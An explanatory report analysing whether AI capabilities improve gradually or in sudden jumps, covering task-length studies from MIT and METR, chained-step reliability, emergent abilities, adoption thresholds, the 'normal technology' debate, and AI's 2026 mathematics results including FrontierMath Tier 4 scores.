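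If AI always succeeded at 60 tasks out of 100 and always failed at the other 40, and task length didn't affect which ones it failed, the curve would be flat at 60%. AI could then master the remaining tasks one group at a time, each quite suddenly, and the average would still rise smoothly. Thompson acknowledges that a two-thirds success rate can mean either that AI does some tasks well every time and others badly, or that it succeeds at the same task only some of the time. The MIT ratings can't show which is the case, because each model answered each case only once.

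METR's data, which include repeated attempts, suggest that the first situation is common in software. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if attempts were independent, a model would get the same result on every attempt at a task about 60% of the time, but it did so 83% of the time. A model tends to be either able or unable to do a given task, so average performance can rise smoothly even when performance on individual tasks changes abruptly.

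Mertens and colleagues found some evidence against sudden changes in whole areas of work. When they compared older and newer models on the same tasks, performance improved by similar amounts in most job families. But these families are so broad that AI could improve smoothly at "office and administrative support" overall while suddenly going from useless to reliable at one clerk's main duty.

The difference from METR may also come from how mistakes build up. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. An agent with a 63% chance of completing a one-hour task would then have only about a 1% chance of completing a ten-hour one (0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.01). The MIT curve gives 57%, so long tasks in that study can't have a constant risk of this kind. Ord has since changed his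 mind about METR's data as well, concluding that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that a success curve across different tasks can't establish this either, because agents that survive the early stages may be working on easier tasks.

The form of the answers probably matters more. To complete one of METR's eight-hour tasks, an agent has to produce something that works, and an early error can ruin everything that follows. The week-long task in the MIT study is to describe a training programme in at most 700 words. A person might need a week to research and plan it, but the AI only has to write a convincing page or two, and a weak paragraph doesn't spoil the rest.

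The results for computing jobs support this explanation. If programming were the reason for METR's steep curve, the MIT curve for computer and mathematical occupations should also be steep. In the first version its slope was only −0.25, and the margin of error rules out anything close to −1. The kind of answer the researchers asked for seems to affect the slope more than the occupation does.

Errors in the time estimates are a less likely cause of the flatter slope. Mertens and colleagues had raters guess how long tasks would take, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks. Random errors in the guesses would make the curve look flatter, but Mertens and colleagues calculated that a typical guess would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn METR's slope into theirs. Most raters gave their estimates after reading the AI's answers, but using only the estimates made beforehand barely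 changes the slope.

METR's steep curve also has weaknesses. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the curve for longer tasks rested on very few examples in early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and none lasting two to four, a pattern that no smooth curve fits well. However, leaving out METR's shortest tasks changes the combined slope only from −1.08 to −0.99, so the contrast with the MIT study doesn't depend on those tasks.

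### Limits of the ratings

The choice of tasks makes AI look more capable than it would across all work. GPT-4 removed more than 7,000 tasks that it rated as likely to benefit little from AI, many of them physical, and GPT-5 kept only cases that a model could complete in text. This screening may also flatten the curve if the removed tasks were both long and hard. *Rising Tides*, a critical blog post, points out that GPT-4 was instructed to count technology expected within the next 12 to 24 months, so the list partly reflects a model's predictions. The post also suggests that people may grade answers to long tasks more generously. Nobody has ruled this out, and a week-long plan takes much more effort to check properly than a restaurant bill.

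Each model had all the facts it needed and wrote one answer. Real work often involves finding the facts, opening files, asking colleagues and correcting mistakes as they come up. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view*, the announcement of the first version, acknowledges that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. That success rate of less than 5% is far below 60%, and it is probably a better guide to whether a company could hand over a whole project.

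The newest models in the study date from August 2025, before the coding agents that impressed programmers that winter, so the study can't show how fast AI improved at office work in 2026. The projection for 2030 extrapolates more than four years ahead from about two years of model releases. Mertens and colleagues call it an upper bound because companies may struggle to keep increasing computing power, but progress could also speed up, as it did on Epoch AI's index in 2024.

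The grant-maker Open Philanthropy and an unnamed technology company paid for the research, and technology companies might welcome the finding that workers have time to adapt. But the researchers report enough of their method and results for others to question their conclusions, so the funding is a much weaker reason for caution than the limits of the tasks.

### Time to prepare

In Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens argues that gradual change gives governments, companies and workers time to adapt. The strongest support for this view is the long gap between usually adequate and nearly perfect work. On the study's trend, the best models would take just under eight years, from late 2026 to mid-2034, to go from 80% to 99% success on 90-minute tasks. Work in which mistakes have serious consequences would change late in that period.

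The metaphors make the difference in timing sound larger than it is. If the slope is −2 and the time horizon doubles every seven months, as METR first estimated, AI would take a little over four years to go from completing 10% of tasks of a given length to completing 90%. At the recent pace of one doubling every 129 days, it would take about two and a half years. On the MIT trend, it would take almost eleven years. People would therefore still have a few years' notice of a crashing wave, provided they were measuring AI's progress on their own tasks.

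If the MIT trend has continued, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks is now about 81%, up from 60% in mid-2024. The projection for the start of 2030 is 94%, so more than half of the projected rise would already have happened.

A flat curve may give individual workers less warning than a steep one. If task length predicted success well, someone whose tasks take eight hours could watch AI master two-hour and then four-hour tasks and estimate when it would master theirs. In the MIT data, length barely predicts which tasks AI will do well, so that worker can't make this estimate. Governments can reasonably use the study to plan for broad improvement in written work, but they can't rely on it to decide which workers will need help first.

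It is an even weaker basis for predicting employment. Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* presented the first version as evidence that AI will not replace workers in large numbers, but Mertens and colleagues measured the quality of answers and did not study hiring or dismissals. They also warn that a 60% success rate doesn't mean that companies can or should automate 60% of tasks. Thompson adds that companies have to pay people to check AI's work and do what it can't, and that getting from "usually right" to "reliably right" is often the most expensive step.

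## Why can steady improvement have sudden effects, and sudden improvement slow ones?

A small gain in reliability can change what AI is useful for, because many jobs require a long series of steps. A system that makes slightly fewer mistakes at each step may go from almost never finishing the job to finishing it most of the time.

### Chained steps

Suppose a job has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If errors are independent, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the whole job about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077). Improving by four percentage points per step, to 99%, raises its success rate on the whole job by more than 50 points, to about 60%.

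Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same reasoning to calculate how long a job can be before the chance of success falls to a chosen level:

number of steps = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

Here p is the reliability of each step and s is the chosen chance of success, which is 50% in the last column of this table.

| Reliability per step | Success on a 50-step job | Steps completed with 50% success |
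|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 14 |
| 99% | 60.5% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 77.8% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 693 |

Once a system is fairly reliable, halving its error rate roughly doubles the length of job it can finish. Going from 99% to 99.5% accuracy would hardly change its score on short questions, but would let it finish jobs about twice as long. Progress can therefore seem to level off on short tests while the length of job that systems can finish keeps growing exponentially.

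The change takes months rather than days. METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every 129 days. If errors per step halve at that pace, they fall from 5% to 1% in about ten months. Monthly tests would show the improvement coming, but someone who tries the system only once a year would find that it had suddenly become useful.

The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to fail and that the system never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested real models by giving them a list of common words, each paired with a number. At every turn a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right. But when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best one's success rate fell below 50% within 15 turns.

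The models also became less reliable as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with ones that included a chosen share of errors. The model made more new mistakes when that share was higher, so a long task can go wrong faster than the formula predicts.

Reasoning models did not have this problem. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in a single turn without writing out its reasoning, whereas R1, the reasoning version, completed more than 100. That was a real jump, though on a very narrow task. On other tasks, a system may be able to check its results and fix its errors, or one error may do little damage, as in the short documents in the MIT study.

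### Emergent abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues reported many abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives their definition: an ability is emergent if models do no better than guessing until they reach a certain scale, and then do much better. One example was modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), accuracy began to rise suddenly once training used more than about 10²² calculations. Other examples were unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) notes that Ganguli and colleagues saw this as a safety problem, since dangerous abilities might also appear without warning.

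Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring might be responsible. Researchers often give a model credit only if its whole answer is right. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right or wrong independently. At 50% accuracy per digit, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 80% the figure is 33%, and at 95% it is 77%. The model improves steadily, but its score on whole answers stays near zero and then shoots up, for the same reason that success on a chain of steps does.

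Any pass mark can have this effect. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the general form is:

A = P(Z > τ)

Suppose the average quality of a model's answers rises from 40 to 45, 50, 55 and 60 over five generations of models, and an answer needs a score of 50 to pass. If the scores of individual answers follow a bell curve around the average with a standard deviation of 5, the share that pass goes from 2% to 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%. Average quality rises by the same amount each time, but 68 of the 96 percentage points gained in the pass rate come in the middle two steps.

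Schaeffer's argument makes such a jump easier to predict, because researchers can follow the underlying score before the pass rate moves. The jump still matters, because an all-or-nothing score is often closer to what people need than a smooth one. An accountant, for example, can't use a total with one wrong digit.

Later research supports part of each position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. Researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous measures, including the error on individual examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that some apparently new abilities are combinations of older ones, such as memory, knowledge of language and the ability to infer a task from examples in the prompt. A claim of emergence is stronger if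 it holds under different scoring methods and prompts, and stronger still if researchers find the mechanism inside the model and show that disabling it removes the ability.

Emergent abilities have been reported on individual tasks, and sudden gains on those are compatible with the smooth rise in record scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index since late 2024. Popular accounts often draw much broader conclusions. In the Mail & Guardian, for example, the company founder Lawrence Woods cites emergent abilities as evidence that AI as a whole "jumps" after quiet plateaus.

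### Sudden changes during training

A single model can also change abruptly during training. The best-known case is grokking, in which a small network learns its training examples but continues to fail on new ones. After much more training, it suddenly begins to get the new ones right. The network has gone from memorising answers to using a general rule.

Research on emergent abilities compares finished models of different sizes, so it can't show when any one of them learned a skill. Grokking happens during the training of a single network of fixed size. The two may have related causes, but evidence of one is not evidence of the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also warns that a model's behaviour and its internal mechanisms can change at different times. A network may be building up a general rule before its test scores improve, in which case a sudden change in behaviour would have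 a gradual cause.

Users see only finished models and compare one with the next, so a skill that appeared in an afternoon of training looks the same to them as one that developed over weeks.

### When a tool becomes worth using

People adopt a tool when it becomes cheaper or more reliable than what they already use. Suppose a company pays a worker $40 to do a task. An AI attempt costs $1, plus $20 of someone's time to check it. If the attempt fails, the worker has to do the task anyway. When AI succeeds half the time, the average cost is $41 ($21 + 0.5 × $40), so the company has no reason to use it. At 55%, the average cost is $39, so switching saves money.

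In the MIT study, success on tasks of a fixed length rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. At that rate, AI would take six to eight months to go from 50% to 55%, and every company with these costs would switch at about the same time. Real companies have different costs. If their break-even points were spread evenly between 40% and 90%, they would switch one by one over five or six years at the same rate of progress. How suddenly demand changes therefore depends on how similar customers' break-even points are, as well as on how fast the technology improves.

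Programmers have a lot in common, since they use similar tools and can run code to see whether it works. Opus 4.5 won many of them over in late 2025 without setting a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Proposed code changes involving AI agents on GitHub rose about 28-fold in ten months, while METR's time horizon, at its recent pace, grows only about fivefold in that time. Part of the difference probably comes from better products built around the models.

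Adoption is also faster when people already own everything else they need. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) explains the sudden spread of the World Wide Web in the 1990s this way. Homes and offices already had computers, many with modems, and the telephone network reached almost everywhere. AI had similar advantages. Before ChatGPT appeared, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, and most office work had moved onto computers.

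The research organisation Forethought expects more cases like this. Its paper *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) accepts that large jumps in technology are rare and that new technology can be slow to spread, but argues that people may still adopt a technology quickly once it is good enough. To forecast the change, we would need to know how good the technology must be for each kind of customer, which general measures of AI ability don't show.

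### Releases

AI companies work with models that their customers can't yet use. Even if a company's best model improves a little every week, the public sees the improvement only when the company releases something.

Before Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's models improved by about 15.5 points a year on the company's own capability index. If a company improved at that pace and released a model every two months, its customers would see gains of about 2.6 points at a time. If it released one every six months, each gain would be nearly 8 points, as large as the one between Opus 4.6 and Mythos.

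Research results sometimes reveal that a stronger model exists. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a mathematical result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. *What the Hell Happened This Week?* (Josh of Arc, 2026) reports that the company had run 10,000 agents for 88 hours on a model it had not yet released. Outsiders learned of the model and one of its most impressive achievements at the same time, whereas OpenAI's staff had watched the model develop.

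People's habits make the steps larger. Someone who tried ChatGPT in early 2024, gave up on it and returned two years later would have seen two years of progress in one day. People who use free versions may also be behind. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer estimated in February 2026 that free versions were more than a year behind paid ones, and pointed out that even paid services often default to a faster, weaker model. He gave no measurements to support his estimate, and the gap varies between companies.

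### Why a sudden advance can spread slowly

Electric motors were available in the late 19th century, but they didn't transform factories until about fifty years later, according to Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow*. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all its machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand along the shafts. Owners gained little by replacing the steam engine with one big electric motor. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work. That required new buildings, new equipment and workers with different training.

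Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to follow a similar course. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that its large effects on the economy and society will take decades. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions will determine how fast AI changes the world and will be able to remain in control of it. The term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

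Their argument separates stages that other forecasts often combine. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a lecture by Narayanan, illustrates them with software:

| Stage | Example from software | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Better language models | Rapid |
| Products | Coding agents built on those models | Slower, because models need tools around them |
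| Early adoption | Programmers learn which work to delegate | Depends on practice and trust |
| Adaptation | Companies and whole industries reorganise | Decades |

Narayanan thinks adaptation has hardly begun, even among programmers. He speculates that it might eventually lead to software made for each person or team, with companies writing their own programs instead of buying them.

Even a very large advance would look undramatic if it spread slowly. Suppose a new AI system could raise a country's output by half once everyone had adapted to it. If that gain were spread evenly over 40 years, it would add about 1 percentage point a year to economic growth, while the same system would add more than 8 points a year if adaptation took five years.

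In AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no announcement of artificial general intelligence would itself bring sudden economic change. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion proved that it worked and which affected the war almost at once. AGI has no agreed test, and a company that built it would still have to turn it into products that other organisations could use. Workers would meanwhile move to tasks that AI had not yet taken over.

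### Replies to "normal technology"

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disagrees mainly about what AI will be able to do. It expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that today's estimates of its limits no longer apply. Narayanan said in July 2026 that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, which recursive self-improvement might cause. But he still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

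The two sides therefore also disagree about whether a much more capable AI would have to wait for people to reorganise. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, but an advanced AI might plan the new layout, write the training manuals and prepare the legal documents. This could remove much of the delay, but not all of it, because managers would still have to approve the plans, and courts and legislatures would have to decide who is liable when a plan goes wrong.

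Dwarkesh Patel argues that companies could take on a capable AI much as they take on staff, which raises a related difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor. Narayanan replies that electricity also failed as a direct replacement for steam. The comparison is fair for today's agents, which need people to specify and check their work, but it would be much weaker if an agent could learn a job as a new employee does.

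The evidence so far is mixed. More than a billion people began using AI within four years of ChatGPT's release, which is hard to reconcile with slow adoption. But the lives and jobs of most of these users have changed little. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians in November that people are adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". The modest rise in software releases also fits Narayanan's account of adaptation, though a few years of slow change can't show that adaptation will take decades.

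Some effects of AI don't require companies or institutions to adapt. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that the bottlenecks apply especially when people want to integrate AI into the economy and get something useful from it. A person flooding a website with AI-written papers doesn't need to integrate anything, and neither does someone searching for flaws in other people's software. The surge in recorded software flaws in 2026 didn't depend on companies reorganising. Slow diffusion is therefore a better argument against sudden economic growth than against sudden security problems.

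### Shumer's essay

In February 2026 Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, published an essay comparing the moment to February 2020, when most people had not yet noticed Covid. The essay received more than 80 million views, according to The Free Press' *Are We at an AI Precipice?* In the version Fortune published, *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) says he no longer does the technical work of his own job. He says he describes an app to an AI system, leaves for four hours and returns to find it finished, whereas a couple of months earlier he still had to guide the system and correct its work.

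Shumer compared his experience to realising that water "has been rising around you and is now at your chest", so he was not saying that AI itself had changed overnight. Chained steps and a threshold of use would explain this well. As long as an agent needed help every half hour, he had to stay at his desk. Once it could finish a project alone, his working day changed completely, even though the agent may have been only somewhat more reliable than before.

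Shumer then predicted that lawyers, accountants, doctors and many others would soon have the same experience. In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, the lawyer Pedro Pavón objected to the comparison with Covid. He pointed out that a virus spreads whether or not institutions are ready for it, whereas AI has to pass through markets, regulation, purchasing departments and liability rules. Shumer had partly conceded this by writing that the effects would take time to "ripple through the economy". His claim that the capability for massive disruption might arrive by the end of 2026 was about what AI could do, so low unemployment in November doesn't refute it.

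Shumer's claims about reliability are easier to check. In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, Gary Marcus complained that Shumer gave no data to show that AI could write complex apps without errors, and that he cited METR's time horizons without mentioning that they are measured at a 50% success rate. But Marcus agreed that something had changed. He quoted a skilled programmer who, like Shumer, had given a system a description and got the right result, but only "sometimes". The programmer thought this made AI more dangerous, because people stop checking work that usually looks right.

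METR's figures support Marcus on this point, since Opus 4.6, one of the two models Shumer recommended, had an 80% time horizon of only about 70 minutes. Shumer described apps with tens of thousands of lines of code as "usually perfect". He may have chosen projects that suited AI or missed faults that a formal test would find.

Shumer also wrote that if AI "kind of works" on a task today, it would almost certainly do it nearly perfectly in six months. That forecast is far too fast for most work, because an improvement that large takes years on both the MIT study's trend and METR's.

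Other critics thought Shumer stood to gain from causing alarm. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* quotes a journalist who mocked Shumer, who sells AI tools, for telling people to pay for such tools. Chilson and Frazier (2026), whose reply in Fortune also begins *Something big is happening in AI*, accepted that AI could do complex work very quickly but called his other conclusions irresponsible. Shumer answered that he had not meant to scare anyone, according to Hindustan Times' *CEO Matt Shumer defends his chilling essay on AI*. He believed people deserved time to prepare even if the chance of such a disruption was small.

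People in the industry were still using the same comparison in October, at a conference of AI researchers, executives and activists in Berkeley. Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, quotes an AI company employee who thought the world was "roughly in December 2019". Eight months earlier, Shumer's essay had compared the present to February 2020, two months later in the pandemic. The comparison conveys how worried its users are, but it does little to help predict when anything will happen.

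That month Jack Clark told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity, a period of extremely rapid technological change, had begun. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) says he was thinking of AI systems that had started to work at the frontier of science, sometimes on their own. Clark and his colleagues at Anthropic see new models before the public does, and work in a field where AI became useful early. Most of his audience would have to wait for the models to be released, and then for their institutions to find a use for them.

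In *I Have Been Writing About AI For 6 Years*, the writer Alberto describes noticing the same contrast on a walk through Lucerne in September. On his phone, he saw warnings from AI companies' employees and one new model after another. When he looked up, the people leaving the old town were still smiling, and he felt an urge to scream.

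## Was AI's progress in mathematics in 2026 a sudden break?

Mathematics is the hardest case for the view that AI improves gradually. In 2025 AI systems could make small improvements to known results. By late November 2026 they had settled two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes the starting point. By late May 2025, Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues had tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have found any one of these results with a few months' work.

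That October Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems left open by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had only found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs a database of Erdős problems, didn't know about. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

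### From Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Real solutions soon followed. In January 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* mentioned reports that GPT-5 had solved Erdős problems on its own. Erdős problems vary enormously in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that many had attracted little attention and turned out to be easy, while others are central to whole fields of mathematics.

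On 20 May an unreleased OpenAI model settled one of the important Erdős problems. The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that this maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points, but the model found arrangements with more pairs than he predicted. The announcement "shook the mathematical world", according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

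OpenAI published ten more results on 1 August, on questions ranging from how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space to the structure of infinite groups. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says there had been no progress on the main result for each problem for at least a decade. Bloom rated these results above the unit distance result.

Anthropic had meanwhile asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the important zeros of the zeta function, a formula closely connected to how the prime numbers are spread, lie on a single line. If he was right, the primes are spread about as evenly as they can be. Claude failed to prove this, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that it showed at least 67.2% of these zeros lie on the line, up from the previous minimum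 of 41.6%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged in August that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

On 8 September OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The question is whether the equations for the motion of a three-dimensional fluid always have smooth solutions, or whether the fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that a fluid that starts at rest can develop a singularity when a smooth outside force acts on it, even though its energy stays finite. This proves statements C and D of the official problem, either of which is enough to settle it. The result leaves open whether a fluid can develop a singularity without an outside force.

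OpenAI's agents built on several years of human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces their strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had constructed singularities by combining an infinite sequence of simpler solutions. The missing step was to make the outside force in those constructions smooth enough to meet the official conditions.

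On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 papers, covering at least 372 long-standing problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company had given its agents about 4,000 problems, so they solved roughly 9%. The new results include the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that rules out zeros in a strip some distance from the critical line. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) cites a ranking by which the release included solutions to 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics.

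Later that month AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which one has to set many variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. It says that the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of variables, whatever the method. OpenAI announced its disproof on 26 October (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a faster method on 16 October.

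On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, a little over three months after Claude's failed attempt. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he chose the two ideas to combine and the setting for combining them, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

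### FrontierMath Tier 4

Famous problems are a poor measure of progress, because nobody can say how much harder one is than another. The FrontierMath Tier 4 benchmark tests successive models on the same problems. Epoch AI introduced it in July 2025 with 50 problems. Most were written by professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each condensed several weeks of research into a question with a checkable answer. A program marks the answers, so models don't have to write proofs.

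When the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath Tier 4 launched, the best score was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%. Epoch AI had once written that AI might not solve some of the benchmark's problems for decades.

A steady gain in log-odds, the measure that Mertens and colleagues used for workplace tasks, can link these two scores:

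ln(0.05 ÷ 0.95) ≈ −2.94

ln(0.976 ÷ 0.024) ≈ 3.71

(3.71 + 2.94) ÷ 14 months ≈ 0.475 a month

At this rate, the score would pass 50% after about 6.2 months (2.94 ÷ 0.475), in January 2026. It would rise from 18% in the third month to 79% in the ninth, which would look like a sudden leap to anyone who checked only in those two months.

However, a straight line fits any two scores, so we need the scores in between to tell whether progress was steady. The table compares the line with the scores of several leading models.

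| Model | Date | Version of the test | Score | Steady line | Score without faulty problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | July 2025 | Original | About 5% | 5% | About 8% |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | Original | 13% | 18% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | January 2026 | Original | 31% | 48% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Original | 38% | 70% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Revised | 90% | 91% | – |
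| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Revised | 98% | 98% | – |

The published scores don't follow the line. They rose by about 0.31 in log-odds a month until March, then by about 0.90 a month until June, nearly three times as fast. But *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch AI changed the test between those dates, correcting 12 of the 50 problems and removing seven others on 12 June.

A model could lose a point on a faulty problem even if its mathematics was right. The last column shows the scores without the 19 faulty problems, assuming the models failed all of them. GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 correct answers would then be out of 29 problems instead of 48. On these figures, progress after March was only about 1.6 times as fast as before. These adjusted scores may be too high, because models may have scored points on some of the faulty problems.

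Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that the test also changed in November 2025, when Epoch began letting models use ten times as much text per problem. The test has only 48 private problems, so each one moves the score by about two points. OpenAI, which paid for the test, had access to 28 of these problems, but this doesn't seem to explain its models' success. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't.

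Tier 4 is therefore compatible with either steady progress or a moderate speed-up in the spring of 2026. It can't be used to measure what happened next, because Astra had almost reached the maximum by September, just as OpenAI began to get its biggest results from a stronger model.

### A jump, a threshold or more effort

That stronger model is the best evidence for a real jump in capability. OpenAI says it had been training the model since 28 August and saw a "step change" in performance. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, admitting in August that the company had tried other major problems without success. Five weeks later, OpenAI had solved Navier–Stokes.

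The autumn's results astonished experts. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in his lifetime. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, he calls the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking". The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035. AI beat expectations, but those expectations may have lagged behind an already steep trend. OpenAI's announcement gives no score for its new model on a test used on earlier models.

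Steady progress can also produce a burst of discoveries once AI reaches the level of professional research. If success on OpenAI's 4,000 problems had risen at the Tier 4 rate of 0.475 in log-odds a month to reach 372 solutions in October 2026, the same effort would have produced about 24 in April and only one or two in October 2025. This resembles what happened, with a few Erdős problems at first, ten major results in August and hundreds in October. The rate comes from a different test, so the calculation shows only that a burst like this doesn't require a jump.

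Repeated tests offer some support for steady progress. The First Proof project gives AI systems ten new research problems in each round, and experts grade the proofs. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) found that the best system solved nine and OpenAI's model solved seven, each two more than in the previous round.

Progress on a single problem can still be abrupt. Epoch AI asked Bloom to choose 68 important Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, and gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. In further tests, Astra solved one of these two problems on all six attempts and the other on all four. It failed at most of the 68 no matter how often it tried. As with METR's software tasks, abrupt changes like these are compatible with a smooth rise in the average.

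The companies also put far more effort into mathematics. OpenAI spent an estimated several million dollars on Navier–Stokes after hearing a rumour that others had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. The October release involved trying thousands of problems instead of a handful.

Mowshowitz describes signs that existing models could already do more than anyone had asked of them. One of OpenAI's August results was a proof that non-sofic groups exist, which had been a central question about infinite groups. People then found that two models already on sale, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, could also prove this in an ordinary chat. These people had an advantage, because they knew the problem could be solved and could tell the models which answer to look for. But perhaps nobody had seriously tried these models on it before.

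Spending per problem explains less of the progress. The ten August solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total at OpenAI's public prices, and each October solution took, on average, as much reasoning as a public model does in about three hours. On First Proof, the two leading systems became cheaper while solving more problems. Epoch AI spent roughly $20,000 on the Erdős problems in the main test, and Astra solved two. When Epoch AI spent more than $220,000, Astra's total rose only to five.

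The October release most plausibly happened because steadily improving models reached research level just as companies began to try far more problems. Anthropic and OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis within weeks of each other, which also suggests that the leading models had reached a similar level. There may still have been a jump for Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, because both proofs came from work inside the companies. Another reason is Keating's first impression that the Riemann proof took a completely different approach from the quasi-Riemann one.

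OpenAI could do much to settle the question by giving its models from January, May and September 2026 the same 4,000 problems, with equal budgets and no access to later papers. If effort was the main cause, the January model would already solve a large share of the 372. If progress was steady, each model would add to the total at roughly the same rate as earlier models. If there was a jump, one model would be far above that trend.

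OpenAI hasn't disclosed which of the 4,000 problems its agents failed to solve. In Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao lists what such announcements tend to leave out, including failed attempts, costs and human help. Scoring OpenAI's September model on the 68 Erdős problems, at $300 per problem, would be a good first step toward judging whether the progress was sudden.

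### Checking proofs by computer

Mathematics may be unusual because a computer can check the answers quickly, which makes it well suited to reinforcement learning. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that as recently as 2021, an OpenAI model scored 55% on a school arithmetic test, slightly below a group of children aged nine to 12.

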